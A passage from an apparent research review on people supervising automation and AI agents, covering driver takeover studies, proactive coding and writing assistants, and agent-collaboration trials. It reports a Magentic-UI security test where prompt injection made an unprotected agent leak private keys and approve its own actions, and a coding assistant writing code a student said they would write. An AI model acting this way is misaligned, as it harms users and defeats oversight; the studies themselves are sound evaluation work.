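More automation was associated with better routine performance and worse recovery from a breakdown. The results for workload and situation awareness are less certain. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the situation awareness result narrowly reached it, although two of its 11 experiments had results in the opposite direction.

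The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. The correlation with recovery was −0.90, but only two of those experiments measured recovery. The result therefore supports the common advice to let software gather and interpret information while people keep choosing what to do, but less strongly than such a high correlation normally would.

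A flight experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) gives some further support for partial automation. In the partly automated condition, a computer found and identified a target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots tracked more accurately with partial or full automation than with manual control, and they responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

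Researchers disagree about how far these findings apply to real workplaces. Most of the 18 experiments pooled in the meta-analysis used students. Jamieson and Skraaning accept its selection criteria as reasonable but doubt that such data can predict performance in any fairly complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers should derive principles from observing complex work.

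### How quickly drivers take over

Partly automated cars have made ordinary people supervisors of automation. The engineering body SAE distinguishes Level 2 cars, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road, from Level 3 cars, which let the driver do something else until the car issues a *takeover request*. The request may be a sound, a light, a vibration or a combination. The driver has to notice it, work out what is happening, choose a response, get hands and feet back on the controls, and steer or brake.

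*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, with the longest from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, or another 37 metres at that speed. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to requests with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, though few studies made that comparison. They were also a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, so drivers may respond more slowly in their first real emergency than the averages imply.

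Conditions with longer average times also had much more variation between drivers, so designers need to allow for slow drivers rather than average ones. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher braking and steering, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Haste could cause the crashes, or dangerous situations might cause both the haste and the crashes. The review also associates urgent requests with 36.7% longer takeover times, whereas Zhang and colleagues found faster responses in urgent situations. The two reviews may classify urgency differently.

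### Reminders and cameras

Drivers using Level 2 automation are supposed to watch the road the whole time. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, by about half a standard deviation, while their mental workload was practically the same as in manual driving. They also did more unrelated tasks in the simulator studies, but the increase on real roads was small and not statistically significant. An experimenter was in the car in nearly all the road studies, which probably made drivers behave more carefully.

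The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, has monitored people driving unsupervised for a month. Its *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two such studies. In the first, three groups drove Volvos with the Pilot Assist system. Two groups became more distracted while using it in the second fortnight than in the first, and the third was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start.

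The other study followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. CBT News reported that they set off 3,858 attention warnings in just over 12,000 miles, about one every three miles. Drivers typically responded in about three seconds, often with a brief touch of the wheel, which was enough to stop the warnings from escalating. The reminders clearly changed what drivers did with their hands, but the study had no comparison group without reminders, so it can't show whether those drivers would have paid even less attention.

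Cameras can check more than whether a driver is touching the wheel. IIHS's *Automation safeguards test and rating protocol* includes tests of whether a system tracks the driver's eyes, head and hands, what happens when something blocks the camera, and how warnings escalate. But a camera can't tell whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about it. People seem willing to accept such monitoring. In IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025), nearly nine in ten owners said they kept their car's attention camera on most or all of the time. Most of those owners believed it made them safer drivers, but the survey didn't test whether it did.

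So far there is little evidence that supervised driving automation prevents crashes. IIHS reported in 2024 that partial automation in BMW and Nissan vehicles had no safety benefit beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking. In Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026), transport experts put misuse of driver assistance among the biggest road risks, along with distraction by in-car features, though the survey measured opinion rather than crashes.

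Cars without any driver have done better. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, although the researchers had to judge from written accounts which incidents would have been reported. This doesn't prove that removing the driver made the cars safer, because Waymo's cars differ from a BMW with lane-centring in many other ways, and taking the supervisor away from a supervised system wouldn't make it drive any better. It does show that keeping a person in charge isn't always safer once the automation is good enough.

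### Shared control

In a takeover, control passes from the machine to the person. *Shared control* combines their commands continuously:

u = (1 − a) × human + a × machine

Here u is the command sent to the motors, and a is the machine's share of it, from 0 for manual control to 1 for full automation. Suppose a person uses a joystick to move a robot gripper to the right at 10 cm per second, while the software predicts that they want the cup straight ahead and commands 10 cm per second forwards. With a = 0.3, the gripper moves at 7 cm per second to the right and 3 cm per second forwards.

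If the guess is wrong, the person has to push against the software. To cancel its command, they need an opposite command a/(1 − a) times as strong, which is equal strength at a = 0.5 and four times the strength at a = 0.8. If the joystick can command no more speed than the software, a person can't hold the gripper still once a exceeds 0.5, so the system needs a separate stop button.

Averaging can also turn two good plans into a bad one. If the person steers left around a post and the software steers right, an equal blend steers into the post. A designer can reduce both problems by raising *a* only when the software can predict the goal with high confidence, and lowering it when the person resists.

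Some partly automated cars already use a simpler form of shared steering, letting the driver steer along with the automation. Others switch the automation off when the driver steers. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), owners of cars with shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely than owners of the other kind to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in tricky situations. They were describing what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

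Shared control matters most to people whose own commands are weak or noisy. Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues tested it in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) with four people, one of them paralysed. A cap of electrodes recorded their brain activity, a decoder turned the signals into movements, and an AI copilot helped steer a cursor or a robot arm towards the likely goal. The copilot raised the paralysed participant's rate of hitting targets with the cursor to 3.9 times the unaided rate. The same participant also used the arm to move four blocks to set positions in about six and a half minutes, which they could not do without the copilot. These gains are large, but they come from one person. The hit rate also doesn't show how much the person contributed and how much the copilot did, which matters if the copilot ever assigns high confidence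 to the wrong block.

Li, Wickens and colleagues studied operators of a simulated robot arm who had automation at different stages of the task. The 2014 meta-analysis includes robot-arm work by the same four researchers, unpublished at the time. In that work, operators with more automation had better routine performance, lower workload and less situation awareness, with rank correlations of +1, −1 and −1 respectively. Perfect rank correlations are easy to get when an experiment has only a few conditions to rank.

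### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call this number *fan-out*, and estimate it as

fan-out = (time a machine runs unattended ÷ time needed to attend to it) + 1.

If each robot runs on its own for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the fan-out, or number of robots one person can operate, is 10/2 + 1 = 6. The person attends to one robot, spends the next 10 minutes on the other five, and returns to the first just as it needs help.

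That schedule has no slack. If the person needs a minute to remember what each robot was doing, attention takes 3 minutes instead of 2 and fan-out falls to 4.3, which in practice means four robots. Several robots can also need help at once. If the running and attention times vary at random (following exponential distributions) but keep their original averages, a person with six robots is busy about 81% of the time, yet on average more than one robot is waiting.

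The formula also assumes that a machine works properly until the person comes back. A coding agent that misunderstands its task in the first minute may spend the other nine building on the mistake. If the reviewer then glances at the result for 30 seconds instead of 2 minutes, the formula gives a fan-out of 21, so careless supervision looks like a gain in productivity.

### Does supervising agents wear down the supervisor?

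*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Mitchell and Ghosh co-wrote the 2025 case against full autonomy, which favoured leaving some control with people. The new paper questions whether people can keep exercising that control. Users have to pursue their own goals while approving actions, following a long stream of plans and tool calls, and foreseeing what could go wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because this load encourages shortcuts and prolonged use of AI erodes the skills needed to catch mistakes.

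AI agents add a danger that the operators of a chemical plant never faced, because developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training can reward agents for producing more of it, which makes careful review even less likely. This feedback loop could arise without anyone intending it. The paper presents it as a possibility and doesn't measure it in a deployed agent.

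The claim combines a loss of attention with a loss of skill, and the evidence for lost attention is much better. Drivers look away more when automation is on, and operators in the pooled experiments recovered less well after breakdowns. In trials with permission prompts, reviewers also caught a smaller share of problems as the session went on. But tiredness or boredom could explain all of this, and both can pass after a break. A lasting loss of skill would develop over months or years, so short experiments can't test for it.

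Mitchell and colleagues offer mixed support for that second part. They cite research on overreliance and declining critical thinking, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The "self-reports" they cite include a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. Much of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do their work, not people who supervise agents. Theirs is a position paper and reports no new experiment. In usage records, experienced users of a coding agent interrupt it more often than newcomers do, which is some evidence against a simple decline. They might have better judgement, or they might just give the agent bigger tasks with more to interrupt. A proper test would spend months following people who supervise agents and similar people who still do the work themselves, and compare how well each group finds errors unaided.

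### The proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the job. An agent could ask users to record their own view before seeing its recommendation or, at important approvals, ask what evidence would change their mind. It could also group related actions for review. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the task without AI, and not let anyone approve actions they would benefit from.

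Two of their proposals would measure how well people supervise. Employers could watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or plant known errors in an agent's output and see who catches them. Planted errors would provide the catch rate required for the expected-utility model. But Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The planted errors would therefore have to be rare, and someone would have to make sure that any missed ones never took effect. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, much as drivers learn to nudge the wheel.

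Most of the individual remedies come from research on decision aids, automation and fatigue. Unaided practice has the clearest rationale, and is similar to Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take hands-on control for a period in each shift. The paper doesn't test the remedies, separately or together, on people supervising agents. It also cites early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

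### Where the comparison with pilots and drivers is weak

The biggest difference is time, because an agent can often wait an hour for an answer without harm, while a car can't stop on a motorway until its driver is ready to take over. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap, as it is for many agent tasks, though not for an agent halfway through moving a company's database. When an agent can pause safely, a takeover time of two or ten seconds is of little use to its designer.

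Agents also leave text, code and files that someone else can check later, whereas a driver has to judge a passing situation once. This makes supervision easier in principle, but it is harder in other ways. A faulty spreadsheet can look tidy, while a car drifting out of its lane is visibly wrong. Drivers have passed a test in the task they take back, and pilots train for theirs, but someone may ask an agent to write a program in a language they have never learned. Practice sessions designed to preserve expertise won't help that person, who has none to preserve and would need either training from scratch or a reviewer who already knows the language.

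## Trials of unrequested suggestions

With proactive suggestions, the person does the work while the software monitors it, unlike pilots and drivers, who supervise a machine that does most of the work. In most designs the person keeps control and continues to practise the skill. The main risk is distraction, since even an ignored suggestion can break their concentration.

### How a proactive assistant works

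Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Need Help?*, tested a programming assistant that works in a chat panel beside the code. It usually starts preparing suggestions when the programmer stops typing for five seconds, provided that 20 seconds have passed since the last suggestion or message. It starts immediately if running the code produces an error. The assistant sends the code, the output of the last run and the earlier chat messages to a language model, with a list of possible kinds of help, such as fixing bugs, adding tests or explaining code. The model writes three suggestions, but the assistant doesn't show them if the programmer has started typing again by the time they are ready.

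Each suggestion appears as a one-line summary. The programmer can open it, preview the change in the code, delete it, or accept it into the conversation to ask follow-up questions. The model takes earlier acceptances and deletions into account when it writes new suggestions.

This assistant treats a programmer's pause as a sign that an offer of help would be welcome. It doesn't calculate how likely the programmer is to want help, which Horvitz's thresholds would require. Other assistants estimate the need for help, for example by using a language model to judge whether the moment is right or by measuring signs of strain. Some use cameras, microphones or screen capture.

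Designs also differ in how they respond when the person ignores an offer. Codellaborator, the programming assistant that Pu, Xia and colleagues tested in *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), first offers help after 30 seconds of inactivity and adds 30 seconds to that wait each time the programmer ignores an offer. The chatbot in *ComPeer* (2024), which supports students under stress, holds back its other planned messages for three hours if the student doesn't answer one. Both systems treat silence as a request for less help, although the person may have disliked only that suggestion or been busy.

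The form of the suggestion affects how much it disturbs people:

- An *inline completion*, as in GitHub Copilot, is faint text after the cursor. The programmer accepts it with a keystroke or types past it.
- A *peripheral cue*, such as a small tag in the margin, signals that help is available without showing it.
- A chat message shows the suggestion, or a summary of it, in a panel beside the work.
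- An *action already begun* changes the document itself, and the person has to notice the change and undo it if they don't want it.

A user who does nothing declines a suggestion made in any of the first three forms, but accepts an action that has already begun. In the latter case, the software has taken over part of the decision.

### Clippy and the research behind it

Microsoft's Office Assistant, introduced in Office 97, is the best-known proactive assistant and also the best-known failure. Its default character, an animated paper clip, became known as Clippy. If someone typed "Dear" at the top of a page, it offered to help write the letter. Many users found it irritating. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007.

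Clippy grew out of a more careful design. *The Lumière Project* (1998), by Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft's research division, describes a prototype for Excel that estimated what the user was trying to do and whether they would want help. It used a *Bayesian network*, a model that combines uncertain evidence into probabilities. The evidence included the user's recent actions, any question they had typed, and a lasting profile of their skills. The prototype offered help unasked only when the probability that the user would want it passed a threshold, which the user could adjust.

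Office 97 included the design's Bayesian analysis of typed questions but left out most of the rest. It had no lasting profile of the user's skills, kept only a short record of recent actions, and didn't combine those actions with the words of a question. The character offered tips based on fairly simple rules rather than an estimate of whether the user wanted help, so an expert could get the same tip as a beginner. These omissions plausibly explain the failure, but Microsoft never released the full design, so nobody knows whether users would have liked it better.

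An early Lumière experiment also revealed a danger that better estimates might not remove. Experts in another room watched people use Excel and sent them advice as if it came from an automated system. People often took wrong advice seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts saw this as a sign that they had guessed the person's goal correctly, and sent more advice of the same kind.

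### Two experiments with student programmers

Chen and colleagues recruited 65 students who could program in Python. Each spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions, in random order. One version offered suggestions, another could also preview them in the code, and the third was more persistent. The tasks included adding features to an online store and working with unfamiliar software packages.

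| Proactive version | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Participants who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant. However, the proactive versions could see the participant's code, while the ordinary assistant couldn't. One participant called the ordinary assistant "pretty useless" for this reason. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant that reads the code and makes unrequested suggestions is better than one that does neither. Some of the gain, perhaps most of it, might remain if the assistant read the code but waited for a question.

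The persistent version raised output about as much as the version with previews, but fewer than half of its users preferred it. Participants called it "distracting" and "annoying". It waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20, showed five at a time instead of three, and lacked some of the model's instructions. Chen and colleagues changed all of these at once, so the lower preference can't be attributed to timing alone.

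Pu and colleagues gave 18 computer science students three small projects, each with a different version of Codellaborator. One version responded only to requests. Another sent messages and edited the code unasked, with no sign of where it was working. The full version did the same but showed the AI's own cursor, a bubble describing what it was doing, and conversations attached to particular lines of code.

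Students spent 34.5 seconds making sense of each response from the version that waited for requests, and about 19 seconds with either proactive version. But the projects took about 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between versions.

Students rated disruption on a seven-point scale at 1.56 for the version that waited, 4.61 for the version with hidden activity, and 3.78 for the full version. Both proactive versions were significantly more disruptive than the one that waited, but did not differ significantly from each other. Pu and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's activity reduced the disruption. Their interviews support this, but the ratings from 18 students can't confirm it.

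Because this assistant could start editing by itself, some disruptions were disputes over who was in charge. In one case, it asked whether it or the student should write an import statement. The student said they would, but the assistant replied "Great I'll do it" and wrote it.

The students engaged with 53% of the 398 proactive interventions, ignored 35%, and found 12% disruptive enough to dismiss or reverse. They engaged most often after pasting in several lines of code (73%), writing a comment (69%) or running the program (67%). Comments were still a risky trigger, because some students wrote them as notes to themselves. Inactivity was also a poor trigger, because students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard.

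Pu and colleagues also report that the largest share of disruptions, 33%, came while students were writing planned code. But 38% of all interactions took place at that stage, so it was no more disruptive than average. Debugging, when students were already looking for help after a failed run, accounted for 26% of interactions but only 7% of disruptions.

### Five days in a working editor

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) tested a proactive assistant with 15 professional developers during five days of their normal work. Laboratory studies with students lack the deadlines and large codebases of such work. The assistant ran inside an editor made by JetBrains, a software company that employs two of the researchers, and offered ways to improve code quality. It made 229 offers at three kinds of moment, one of which was just after a *commit*,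 when a developer records a finished set of changes.

| Trigger | Offers | Share that developers opened |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | 155 | 52% |
| Request to the AI that a model judged ambiguous | 35 | 46% |
| Refusal of an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% |

Developers dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a refused edit (about 24 dismissals), but only 23% of those that followed an ambiguous request. Across both triggers, the dismissal rate was about 43%. Kuo and colleagues present the 62% figure as an example of how people receive interruptions in the middle of a task, but it covers only one trigger, and ambiguous requests also occur mid-task.

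The triggers also differed in what the assistant offered and where the offer appeared. After a commit, it offered to review finished work. After a developer refused an AI edit, it offered more AI help, which one developer said felt "like advertisement". The offer appeared as a pop-up in the corner after a commit and as a cue near the cursor at other times. The results are good evidence that developers are fairly open to a review after a commit, but they can't separate the effect of timing from these other differences.

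The sample makes small differences hard to interpret. The usage logs cover 18 machines, of which only 8 were still active on the fifth day. Kuo and colleagues note that engagement stayed stable over the week, but it could have looked stable because people who disliked the assistant stopped using it. The overall rate also gives more weight to developers who commit often.

Kuo and colleagues also measured how long developers took to interpret a suggestion, from its appearance until they pressed "Accept" or "Copy". Developers averaged 45.4 seconds for proactive suggestions and 101.4 seconds for help they had requested. But the editor could directly apply 85% of the proactive suggestions, compared with 58% of the requested ones. The rest were fragments of code that the developer had to adapt. Developers may also ask for help mainly with their harder problems.

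The statistical test behind the comparison is also weak. It is meant for matched pairs, such as the same developer's times under two conditions, but the researchers drew 33 sessions of each kind at random. Even a real time saving could mean that developers checked the suggestions less carefully.

### What writers mean by good timing

Commits give programming clear boundaries, but most other work has fewer. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 employees of a software company who wrote with proactive help for a week. They created their own "partners", such as one that suggests evidence or questions the ethics of an idea. For each partner, they chose one or more triggers (a pause, the end of a sentence or a selection of text) and described when its help would be useful. After a trigger, a language model read the draft, the writer's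 goal and the last 15 seconds of keystrokes, then chose up to two partners or none.

A chosen partner appeared as a small tag beside the text. If the writer clicked it, the partner first said what the writer seemed to be doing and then asked a question. If the writer kept typing, the tag faded after 15 seconds. Participants liked that it was easy to ignore, and most preferred questions to instructions. One participant objected that a question is little use to someone who doesn't know what they have missed.

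Writers opened 42% of the 1,100 offers. They ignored 64% of offers made after a pause, 56% after the end of a sentence, and 35% after a selection. In interviews, they considered an offer well timed if it matched what they were trying to do at that moment, regardless of what had triggered it. For example, they wanted help after a pause if they were stuck, but not if they were working out the next sentence. Most partners had all three triggers switched on, and the writers relied on their written descriptions to narrow down the right moments.

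Zhang and colleagues conclude that an event such as a pause should prompt the software to assess the situation, not to interrupt. This fits the failure of the inactivity trigger in Codellaborator. Participants in Zhang's study rated the help 8.1 out of 10 for usefulness and 7.9 for timeliness, but had no other version to compare it with, and all of them already used AI for writing at least weekly. The study is more useful for explaining what people want than for showing that their writing improved.

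### Personalising the timing

If a pause means different things for different people, an assistant could learn to interpret each person's behaviour. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 32 people answering general-knowledge questions. Sensors on two fingers measured changes in sweating, and software tracked hesitation in mouse movements. When the resulting estimate of mental strain passed a threshold, the system offered to explain any part of the question the person selected.

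The threshold started at 12, and the system adjusted it after every question.

| What happened | Change in threshold | Effect on later offers |
|---|---|---|
| No offer, wrong answer | −4 | Much more likely |
| Person accepted help, wrong answer | −2 | More likely |
| Person accepted help, right answer | −1 | Slightly more likely |
| No offer, right answer | +1 | Slightly less likely |
| Person declined help, wrong answer | +2 | Less likely |
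| Person declined help, right answer | +4 | Much less likely |

Everyone also used a version that reversed these adjustments and one that made random adjustments. The same model wrote the explanations in all three versions. People answered 62% of the questions correctly with the normal rules, 55% with random adjustments and 51% with reversed ones. The difference between the normal and reversed rules is about two questions in a block of 20. Liu and colleagues' headline gain of 21 percentage points is relative to an earlier calibration block in which people scored 41%, so it includes the benefit of getting help at all.

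This is the best evidence here that well-chosen moments improve results, but the adjustments changed which questions came with an offer, not whether the same offer arrived a few seconds earlier or later. They also changed how much help people received. On average, people accepted 9.8 explanations with the normal rules, 6.8 with random adjustments and 6.0 with reversed ones, so part of the gain may come from more help rather than better-timed help.

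The method would be hard to use in ordinary work. The system had the difficulty of each question in advance and could check immediately whether each answer was right, but a writing assistant has neither piece of information. Some participants also began to wait for help and became frustrated when it didn't come, which may be an early sign of dependence.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant trained on simulated conversations with 1,000 invented users, which then adapts to each real user from simple feedback. It learns when to make suggestions, which goals matter most to the user, how much it may do without asking, how to phrase things, and how its behaviour should change from place to place. In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalised responses and reported more trust as the assistant adapted. Because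 the assistant adapts in all these ways together, the study doesn't isolate the effect of better timing.

### Does timing matter more than content?

Liu and colleagues say ComPeer found that "timing matters more than content quality", and they describe a trial with 18 users. The trial had 24 users and compared a chatbot that starts conversations with one that only replies. After a week, both groups reported less stress, with no significant difference between them. The trial can't show whether timing matters more than content, because the two chatbots differed in both. Liu and colleagues also misreport the number of participants in both student programming experiments, so the original papers are a safer source for all these results.

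None of the trials here varied timing and content separately. Liu and colleagues kept the source of the explanations constant, so their trial shows that timing matters, but not that it matters more than a good explanation. There are also clear signs that content matters. Participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment gave irrelevance as a reason for disliking suggestions. In the JetBrains study, one developer complained that the assistant summarised a commit and presented the summary as its suggestions.

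The timing and quality of a suggestion may not be fully separable. A writer searching for an example would welcome one at that moment but might resent a comment on grammar, so the right moment depends on what the assistant offers. A direct test would give people good and poor suggestions at good and poor moments, in all four combinations, and compare the quality of their finished work.

### What acceptance rates leave out

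"Acceptance" can mean different things in different studies. In the JetBrains study, engaging with an offer meant opening it. Developers opened 52% of offers made after commits, but only 27% of participants rated the assistant's suggestions as reliable. Writers in Zhang and colleagues' study saw only a partner's name and emoji before deciding whether to click, so the share they opened does not measure the quality of the suggestions. Chen and colleagues recorded 69 acceptances and 6 rejections, an acceptance rate of 92%, but most people used suggestions by opening, copying or previewing them and never pressed the accept or reject button.

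A person can also accept a suggestion that is wrong, as the Excel users in the Lumière experiment did. An assistant that learned from their clicks would have raised its confidence in wrong suggestions. Acceptance also doesn't show whether the person understands the suggestion. Half of the students who used Codellaborator came to rely on it to write the code while they observed and reviewed. Several worried about losing their understanding of the program.

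Acceptance rates also leave out the times when an assistant should have offered help and didn't. Liu and colleagues could count these because they asked people after every question whether they had needed help. With the normal rules, the system missed an average of 21% of the occasions when people said they had needed help, compared with more than 40% under the other two versions. A designer who looks only at acceptance might make the assistant more cautious, which would raise the rate but leave more people without the help they need.

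Acceptance rates also leave out the time lost to ignored offers, which can reverse a comparison between assistants. In an invented example, each accepted suggestion saves two minutes and each ignored one wastes half a minute. A cautious assistant that makes 10 offers, of which the person accepts 8 (80%), saves 15 minutes overall. A busier one that makes 100 offers, of which the person accepts 50 (50%), saves 75 minutes. If each ignored offer instead breaks the person's concentration and wastes three minutes, the cautious assistant still saves 10 minutes but the busier one wastes 50, even though the acceptance rates are unchanged.

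## Trials of agents that share a task with a person

When an agent does part of the work instead of only making suggestions, the agent and the person need ways to divide the task, follow each other's progress and pass control back and forth.

A plan can divide the task by naming who does each step. A shared document or browser lets both parties see and change the same work, so neither has to describe every edit. The agent can ask a *clarifying question* if the request is unclear or it gets stuck. The person can also pause the agent, take over for a few steps and hand back control. The agent then has to find out what the person changed, or it may repeat or undo that work.

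### Booking a shuttle with Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that has all these features. A coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, assigns steps to other agents that browse the web, write code or handle files. It can also assign steps to the user, whom it treats as another member of the team.

In the paper's main example, an employee wants a seat on the next day's shuttle to work. The Orchestrator first checks whether the request is clear and asks a question if it isn't. It then drafts a plan as a list of steps, each with a title, details and the agent responsible. The employee corrects the booking link, specifies the pick-up spot and presses "Accept". The browsing agent then starts work in a browser that the employee can see and use. When it picks a seat the employee doesn't want, the employee interrupts,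 chooses another in the same browser and lets the agent continue. If the plan stops working, the Orchestrator drafts a new one and asks for approval.

The agent then calls the employee back to enter payment details and approve the booking. To determine when the agent needs approval, Magentic-UI's developers labelled each kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does. Clicking a button could do anything, so a separate model assesses whether each click needs approval. After the booking, the employee checks the action record to confirm that the agent booked the right shuttle, and saves the plan for next time.

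How often the agent asks for help depends on a short instruction in plain English. Mozannar and colleagues tell the Orchestrator that the user can clarify the task or get past a website's test for bots, but that it should try the other agents first. They had no data on the right moments to interrupt, so they settled on the wording by trying out the system rather than calculating thresholds as Horvitz did.

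### Magentic-UI's evaluation

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that can require web searches, files and code. A language model played the user. It commented on plans, answered the agent's questions, and gave a final answer itself if the agent did not. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Simulated user | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
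|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None |
| A stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o, with notes on how to solve each task | 51.9% | 10% |

The last row shows a gain of 21.6 percentage points from very few questions, but up to 18 of those points could come from the 18% of tasks in which the simulated user supplied the final answer. That user's notes often contained the correct answer. Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human help, since a real person can step in at any time. But the figure could equally be too high, because real people seldom have a written solution in front of them.

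Twelve people also used Magentic-UI for an hour, with three tasks running at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a spreadsheet, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. People sometimes took over to correct the agent, which was slow and made mistakes such as looking up Monday's prices instead of a weekend's. A better model would make those takeovers unnecessary. People also took over to make a choice themselves, explore something related, or keep a password private, and they would still have those reasons however good the model was.

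Six of the 12 participants thought the agent didn't need permission to put an item in a shopping basket. Yet five wanted it to ask more questions, for example about their budget or diet, when a request was vague. Participants seem to have objected to questions with obvious answers rather than to interruptions in general. Only five said they would like to use the system frequently, and the study didn't measure whether it saved anyone time.

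A separate security test used 24 attack scenarios, including *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page. No attack succeeded against the default settings. With the protections off, hidden instructions led the agent to leak private keys and to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. The protections included permission prompts and isolation from the user's files and logins, so it isn't clear how much the person's approval contributed to blocking the attacks.

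### Planning and working in turns

People often find out what they want only after seeing some results, so *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor in which scientists can switch between planning and carrying out the plan. A researcher highlights a question in their notes, and an agent running on GPT-4o proposes a plan. The researcher edits the steps and assigns each one to the agent or to themselves. The agent stops when it reaches a step assigned to the researcher. The researcher can also correct an intermediate result before the next step uses it, for instance by deleting irrelevant papers from a list.

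Sixteen researchers tried both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same agent, for about 25 minutes each, on questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 against 3 for chat. They spent 34% of the session inspecting output with Cocoa and 54% with chat, and did more editing with Cocoa. Both had a median usefulness rating of 3.5, and ease of use didn't differ significantly. There is no sign that Cocoa improved the researchers' results, but a study of 16 people could easily miss a small improvement.

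In the lab, most participants gave nearly every step to the agent, some out of curiosity. Seven participants then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading, developing arguments and working out what was new about an idea. Short lab sessions may therefore underestimate how much work people want to keep, although seven volunteers may not be typical.

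### Sharing a browser

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the agent in the person's own browser. The agent highlights the button or text box it is about to use, explains why, and goes ahead after five seconds unless the person objects. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If the person takes over, the software records their clicks and typing, and a language model turns the recording into a list of actions that the agent reads when it resumes.

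The test used 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, with GPT-4o and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Person with Llama | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

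The improvement over GPT-4o alone is large, but over the person alone it is only one or two tasks out of 27, and the "users" were three of the paper's authors. Counting steps also leaves out the effort of watching. Someone who takes one step still has to check the agent's other six, with five seconds for each. With the weaker model, people took less than half as many steps as they did alone but completed fewer tasks.

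### Collaborative Gym

In CowPilot, the person and the agent take turns, whereas *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) lets either of them act or send a message at any time. Each change to the shared work triggers a notification, and the agent then acts, messages the person or waits. The tasks were planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing a table of data.

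In the first set of trials, GPT-4o played the user and had information that the agent lacked, such as travel preferences. Four models powered the agent. The table shows the results when GPT-4o was also the agent's model, with scores from 0 to 1. Shao and colleagues scored only finished work, so the last column includes unfinished tasks as zeros.

| Task | Condition | Finished within the step limit | Score when finished | Score over all tasks |
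|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan | Agent alone | 87% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| | With simulated user | 74% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Related work | Agent alone | 96% | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| | With simulated user | 97% | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Data analysis | Agent alone | 99% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| | With simulated user | 89% | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Collaboration improved the finished work in all three tasks, but when unfinished attempts are also counted, it helped in only one. Many failures happened because the agent ignored messages or repeated its own actions until it ran out of steps.

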